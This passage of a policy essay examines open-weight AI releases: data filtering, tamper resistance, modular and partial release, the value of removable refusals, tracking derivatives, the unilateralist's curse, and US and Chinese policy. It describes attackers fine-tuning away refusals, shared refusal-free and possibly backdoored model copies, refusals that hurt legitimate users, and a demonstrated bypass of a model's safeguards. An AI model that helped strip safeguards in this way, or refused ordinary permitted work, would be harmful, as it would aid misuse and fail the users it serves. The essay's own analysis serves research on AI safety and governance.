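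A model that knows no medicine can still learn to recognise and refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford found that, after training to refuse such questions, a model whose original training data had medical words removed refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. But when whole medical documents had been removed instead, the model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

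In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data, then interrupted training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting some of them. For a model with about one billion weights, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text to undo this as to undo filtering alone. But that was only 2.1 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the text in the original training. The method also did more damage to the model's ability in biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep.

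These figures aren't directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the studies used different subjects and different definitions of recovery. In all the studies, intervening during training worked better than trying to remove knowledge afterwards. None shows that this would stop an attacker with money and data.

#### Which abilities filtering can remove

Thinking Machines suggests that biology suits filtering because much of the knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from specific documents. A sufficiently capable model might still work out some of what is missing. These studies can't rule that out, because their largest model has only about a twenty-fifth as many weights as GPT-3.

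Filtering probably helps least with hacking, which has been the main concern in recent alarm about open-weight models. Attackers and defenders need much the same understanding of software, and Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive from defensive skills as an open question. Filtering also seems to work poorly for behaviour that needs no specialist knowledge, such as producing insults. Results also depend on how a developer does the filtering, since Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found one version ineffective for gpt-oss.

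### Publishing only part of a model

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers who need it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative that adds small modules to a model and directs what the model learns about each sensitive subject mainly into one of them. Removing the virology module removes most of the model's knowledge of virology. A developer could publish the weights without that module and host the complete model for approved researchers.

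They tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, which stood in for a company's private code. The results closely matched those of separate models trained on filtered data, but took one training run instead of five. They tested the general approach on models with up to 5 billion weights, and the separation improved as the models got larger. They used only about half a million tokens when they tried to restore a missing subject, so the result is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do. Casper and colleagues' doubts about hacking also apply here, since a cybersecurity module would hold knowledge that defenders need.

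A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a few of its layers on its own servers. Nobody could then run the full model without permission, so the release would be reversible, at least in principle. Casper and colleagues point out that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions, and that nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to hide. Sending data between the user and the developer's servers also makes the model slower. Encrypting the model is further from practical use, because current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights.

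### What removable safeguards are worth

Is it worth training a model to refuse harmful requests if people can remove the refusals? Tse and colleagues think removable protections still prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated users and give other developers something to build on. Someone who asks for help with a fraud on impulse may give up after a refusal. A company that uses the model in a homework app gets some protection for children without building it themselves.

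The effect is weaker than it looks, because most users don't have to remove anything themselves. One skilled person can alter a popular model and share the result with everyone. Other users then only have to find the altered copy, trust it and run it, which is easy for a small model and harder for one that needs a cluster of chips.

Suppose 1,000 casual users would each do $500 of harm with a model, and ten determined attackers would each do $1 million. If refusals stop 80% of the casual users and none of the attackers, they prevent $400,000 of harm out of $10.5 million. Refusals are worth having if they have few drawbacks, but preventing that much harm should hardly affect the decision to publish the weights.

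Refusals hurt legitimate users, as they did when hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's engineers. With open weights, a skilled user can alter the model, but a small charity with no engineers can't. It might instead download a stranger's altered copy, which could contain hidden malicious behaviour. 10a Labs found 1,643 published applications that use or recommend models without refusals. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or malicious purposes. These figures describe how the applications are designed, not how people have used them.

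A model can also lose safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals. *Beyond the Binary* adds that standard tests often fail to detect the change. A bank that adapts a model for customer service should therefore repeat the safety tests on its own version instead of relying on the original developer's results.

No one knows how many people a refusal stops. Researchers could give volunteers a harmless task that an open-weight model refuses, then count how many give up, how many find an altered copy and how many use another tool. If nearly everyone got around the refusal within an hour, the argument from casual misuse would be weak.

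### Tracking models after release

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can learn only indirectly how people use them. Much of the public evidence comes from Hugging Face, which counts downloads. *The ATOM Report* (2026) identified derivatives, models made by altering other models, using a tag that names the parent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads are of models altered at least twice.

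Uploaders fill in the tag themselves, so anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave it out. Download counts are also a rough measure of how much a model is used, since one copy may serve thousands of people or none.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 models without refusals among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The site had flagged only about 17% of those 11,598 under its content policy. But the supply is concentrated, with three accounts having produced 52% of the compressed copies, according to 10a Labs. One of those accounts has since disappeared from the site along with its models. Researchers could check how many of its copies other people have replaced to learn whether removing a major distributor reduces the supply for long.

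Casper and colleagues describe three technical aids:

- A watermark in the weights can identify a model, but compressing, retraining or merging the model can make current watermarks undetectable.
- Comparing two sets of weights can reveal whether one model descends from the other. Checking 200,000 models against just 100 well-known ancestors would take 20 million comparisons, and current methods struggle with models that have several parents.
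- A cryptographic proof could show that a developer really left certain data out of training. For large models, producing one takes far too much computing at present.

The first two could help investigators trace a model after an incident, but they don't reveal what someone is doing with a private copy. To learn about such use, Tse and colleagues suggest studying how people misuse similar hosted models and sharing incident reports. They also see model distribution sites as one of the main remaining places to check users' identities. Those checks would slow new downloads but wouldn't affect existing copies.

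### Unsolved technical problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Several are about filtering training data. It isn't clear whether a dangerous ability can emerge from harmless data, or whether larger models need stricter filters, since they may learn more from the few dangerous documents that slip through. No one has tested how much filtering helps in large models that can search the web. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that lacks the filtered knowledge might search badly too. To test this, researchers could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tools and compare them on long, harmless laboratory-planning tasks.

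Developers have published little that would help. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025. The documentation for six mentioned filtering or otherwise curating data for safety, often in a few sentences. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of what an attacker could do by altering the weights. None of the documentation mentioned training to resist tampering, staged release or ways to trace the model. Developers may have done some of this without reporting it. One of the ten was an earlier GLM model, so Z.ai's public delay of GLM-5.3 a year later was a change for the company.

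The hardest problem may be deciding how much resistance to tampering is enough. A developer could train a large model on filtered data and, before publishing it, let independent teams try to restore a harmless stand-in for the missing knowledge. Each team would have a fixed budget, say $100, $10,000 or $1 million, and some would have to find their own data. If the $100 teams succeeded without being given the data, the developer should decide on release as if the filter didn't exist. If only the $1 million teams succeeded, the filter would stop most individuals from restoring the knowledge themselves, but one successful team could still share its version with everyone.

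## Who decides on a release

A developer with a finished model can usually publish the weights without asking anyone. If several developers have similar models, the public gets the capability as soon as one of them publishes, even if all the others decide against it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls the resulting bias towards action the unilateralist's curse.

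### The most optimistic laboratory

Suppose five laboratories each have a model whose release would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 ≈ 41%

With ten laboratories, it is 65%.

Even if these laboratories all want what is best for everyone and their estimates are unbiased, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides what happens, much as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues give the real case of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, did so because he thought that a few "could do little harm", but they became the country's most hated pest.

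The 41% figure holds only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same faulty test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would stay near 10% however many laboratories there were. Nobody knows how independent their judgments are. Researchers could find out by giving several safety teams the same evidence about an old model and comparing their decisions.

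### Ways to lift the curse

Laboratories could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone publishes. This often helps, but well-informed people still disagree, and sharing the evidence is sometimes dangerous. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI could not have consulted widely about their cryptographic weaknesses without spreading knowledge of them.

A laboratory can also correct for the curse by itself, by assuming that it is the most optimistic of the group and publishing only if the release still looks good. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a laboratory's estimate of a release's value should be before it publishes, when the true values of possible releases and the errors in judging them each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lone laboratory should publish on any estimate above zero. With two laboratories, each should publish only if its estimate is above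 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

This caution also prevents some good releases. Under the same assumptions, if a release has a true value of −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance that at least one of four laboratories publishes from 50% to 9%. If the true value is +0.5, the chance falls from 99% to 77%. The threshold is still worth having on average, but it works only if the laboratories know roughly how many others face the same decision. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents are not subject to the curse simply by being agents.

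Laboratories could instead keep their own opinions but let a law, a custom or a vote decide, an approach that Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." In the example of five laboratories, a majority would approve the harmful release less than 1% of the time. But somebody has to decide who votes. If only laboratories that have the model can vote, that excludes any laboratory that stopped building such models because they seemed too dangerous, as well as the millions of people whom the release might affect. And a laboratory that intends to publish whatever the result probably shouldn't vote.

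#### When caution does the damage

Requiring everyone's consent has the opposite fault. If each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good release harmful, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same curse in reverse, and cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A majority vote makes both errors less likely, provided that the laboratories obey it.

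*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also argues against suppressing unilateral action on historical grounds. It uses a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now call progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries would have stopped. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them.

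Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that earlier scholars were too deferential, and that the curse may have corrected for this bias, which is now much weaker in science. Neither side has counted cases. A fair count would start with a list of unilateral releases drawn up before anyone looked at how they turned out.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks institutions already manage the problem in many fields. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI involves all three. Hosting a model is somewhat like passing on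 the drug, because the provider can still withdraw it, while publishing the weights is more like skipping the trials, because they can't be recalled.

### Who profits from each choice

Real companies also have money at stake. In Commey's welfare model, a private laboratory chooses the policy that maximises

profit − χ × harm

where χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory bears itself. Society counts all of the harm, and also the benefits to people who never pay the laboratory.

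Suppose, as an invented example, that publishing a model's weights would bring users $300 million of benefits, do $100 million of harm and cost the laboratory $80 million in lost subscriptions. Society would gain $120 million overall, but the laboratory would keep the weights private to avoid its own loss. Now suppose that publishing another model's weights would bring $100 million of benefits, do $200 million of harm and earn a chip maker $50 million in extra sales. Society would lose $50 million overall, but if the chip maker bore 5% of the harm, it would still gain $40 million and might lobby for the release.

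Critics point to the timing of the closed laboratories' warnings. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, who thinks American companies are calling for slower development partly from real concern and partly because cheaper Chinese models threaten their business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute fears the companies could form a "safety cartel". The Manhattan Institute adds that the leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly for fear of distillation, while asking Congress for antitrust protection so they can cooperate on security.

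Supporters of openness have just as much to gain. Nvidia, which organised the July letter supporting open weights, sells chips to the people who run such models and wants to sell more to the people who train them. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the US government agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By May, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Hosting companies can sell access to an open-weight model without having paid to train it. On 25 August, open-weight models handled 54% of the text passing through one such platform, Vercel's AI Gateway, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source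 ecosystem it seeks*.

A motive for making a claim is a good reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Tom's Hardware says this of the closed laboratories' safety concerns, and the same is true of Nvidia's claim that outside scrutiny improves security. Evidence from people who don't sell models or chips deserves more weight, though government testers have national interests. It would also help to record what each company recommends and check whether its advice changes when its products do, for example after a closed laboratory starts publishing weights.

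### Who decides today

The developer usually decides whether to release a model. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped attack its safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). They could report their findings to Anthropic, but the company decided whether to launch. Limits that a developer sets for itself, such as OpenAI's High level of risk, are similarly weak because the developer can change them.

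Biologists have more experience of deciding together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused their research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause ended after the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. In the early 2000s, after the publication of two studies that some people thought could help someone make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for easily misused information and to seek outside advice on them. Bostrom and colleagues think this agreement may have helped to lift the unilateralist's curse despite having no legal force.

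Journal screening worked when authors needed a journal to publish their work. An AI company can put its weights or a paper on its own website, so a comparable review would require the developer's consent. The new Cryptography Incident Review Group, which examined Anthropic's lattice results before publication, is a small step toward such a review. A good test of any such committee is whether its advice ever stops or changes a release the developer wanted.

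The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks" to evaluate them, test them against attackers, protect them from theft and hacking, and report serious incidents. Von Thun values the act because it involves people beyond the industry's leaders in deciding what risk is acceptable. Developers can evaluate and test an open model before publishing it, but incident reporting works less well for open releases because a developer that can't see how people use its weights will miss many incidents.

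### The United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies for early access to their models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the government may examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. Officials explained the testing framework to companies at a private meeting on 4 August and may never publish it.

Accounts of the framework therefore come from unnamed people who know about the meeting. These people agree that it is voluntary and leaves out open-weight models. Xinhua describes an exemption for American open-weight models, and The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* describes one for Chinese models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report an exemption for open models generally, which would explain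 both accounts. Xinhua adds that the government might review exempt models later if they make a breakthrough in capability.

The exemption was a setback for Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory tests for both open and closed models. It also covers the wrong models if the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, because the August framework concentrates on closed models, which their providers can still repair or withdraw. NTIA, a US government agency that studied open weights under a 2023 executive order, observed that restrictions work best on models that have not yet been widely released, but that evidence good enough to justify a restriction may appear only after release.

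The practical case for the exemption is that Chinese laboratories would have little reason to join a voluntary American programme, and US officials can download and test their models once the weights are out, as CAISI already does. Such tests can warn defenders, but they come too late to stop the release. American developers of open-weight models are easier to reach, and they could submit a model a month before publishing its weights. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, opposes formal regulation, which he says would hurt the industry and be out of date within 48 hours.

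#### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government had used a much stronger power two months earlier, in the June order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. A US official confirmed that the order was an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export controls against a specific leading AI model.

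The reason for the directive is less clear. Anthropic said that it gave no details and that officials offered only spoken evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic also said that the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The Amazon researchers' work apparently went further, since in one case they got Fable to write an attack. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government later lifted the controls without explaining them, and that the controls had followed the Pentagon's decision to flag Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Publishing the directive and the technical report behind it would show whether officials had found a serious danger, misunderstood a small one or acted for some other reason.

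Anthropic wants a law that lets officials block unsafe releases through a fair and open process based on technical facts. But it objected that the standard applied here would halt nearly all new models, since no provider can make safeguards that nobody can bypass. The company has an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is sound if the evidence was as weak as Anthropic says.

#### Bills in Congress

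Congress has not passed such a law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require companies that train the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations. It would also override state laws on how companies build models (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues report that after the Democrats won both houses in November, the bill's Democratic author began rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. The bill came from an earlier draft that would also have given CAISI a firm legal basis and $100 million a year to evaluate models and write voluntary standards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

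The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, would promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of foreign ones. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, so it is far from becoming law. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the Commerce Department would look for barriers to the use of American open models, and would assess models from "foreign adversaries" for risks to data, censorship, weak safeguards and help with weapons. It would then publish the results.

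The Chinese state newspaper Global Times says the bill applies a double standard. The criticism is fair on safety, though the newspaper has its own reasons for making it. According to the sponsor's summary, the risk assessment covers only foreign models, but a criminal can misuse an American open-weight model just as easily. If the department ran the same tests on both, the results would be more useful to defenders and harder to dismiss as propaganda.

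The bill would not ban Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over distillation either. Zhou describes a mixture of technical defences, limits on government purchasing and support for American competitors.

### China

In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called on AI developers to "encourage open source and openness". Many people took this as approval for publishing model weights, but the same speech called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and ended with a warning about loss of control (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Chinese rules on generative AI similarly treat development and security as equally important. Webster concludes that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance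 them.

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Since it let them publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in those models. The releases have brought China prestige, foreign users and possibly more customers for its cloud companies. They also help start-ups attract investors and staff.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this policy, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would have to organise on. A cyber threat to China's own interests seems a more likely reason. Eleven days after Webster's article appeared, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which was much better at building cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, so officials have either not yet set a limit or set one above GLM-5.3's abilities. If officials ordered a particular model to be delayed or withheld and gave their reason,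 that would reveal more about Chinese policy than another speech.

### When another country can publish a substitute

A national rule reduces the number of laboratories that can make a harmful mistake, but its benefit depends mostly on how the laboratories outside the rule behave. In the example of five laboratories, if three are in a country whose rule reliably stops harmful releases, the chance that at least one laboratory publishes falls from 41% to 19%. If the other two each have a 30% chance of publishing, the rule only reduces the total from 64% to 51%.

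The effect of a rule also depends on which models it covers. American laboratories already keep the weights of their strongest models private, so a US ban on open weights would mainly stop the release of weaker ones. Raschka estimates that the best American open-weight model is almost three months behind the best Chinese one. Banning it would therefore keep very little capability from attackers, who could download the Chinese model instead. Hedlin argues that a ban would make things worse because the rest of the world would rely on Chinese models. He wants the leading American laboratories to sell smaller laboratories the right to distil their models.

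A rule would matter much more if an American company wanted to publish a model well ahead of anything available abroad, because stopping that release could delay attackers by several months. This favours rules based on what a model can do, not on whether it is open or where it comes from.

Governments can reach foreign developers more easily by controlling chips. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule on renting chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as closing a way around limits on shipping chips. Anyone who supplies advanced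 chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Such controls may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but they can't affect weights that people already have. They could also encourage open releases. Webster notes that Chinese start-ups lack the chips to serve all their users while training new models, and publishing the weights lets other companies host the models. Researchers could test this by checking whether Chinese laboratories that are short of chips publish their best models more often than those with plenty.

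The remaining option is for both countries to accept the same rule. Hedlin thinks this would be easier if the United States also had leading open-weight models, because both governments would then be giving up something comparable. Otherwise, an American proposal to restrict open weights could look like an attempt to cripple China's industry. Compliance would be fairly easy to check for published models, since either government could download the weights and repeat the other's reported tests. Models that a laboratory keeps to itself would be much harder to check, and an agreement on open weights alone would not cover them.
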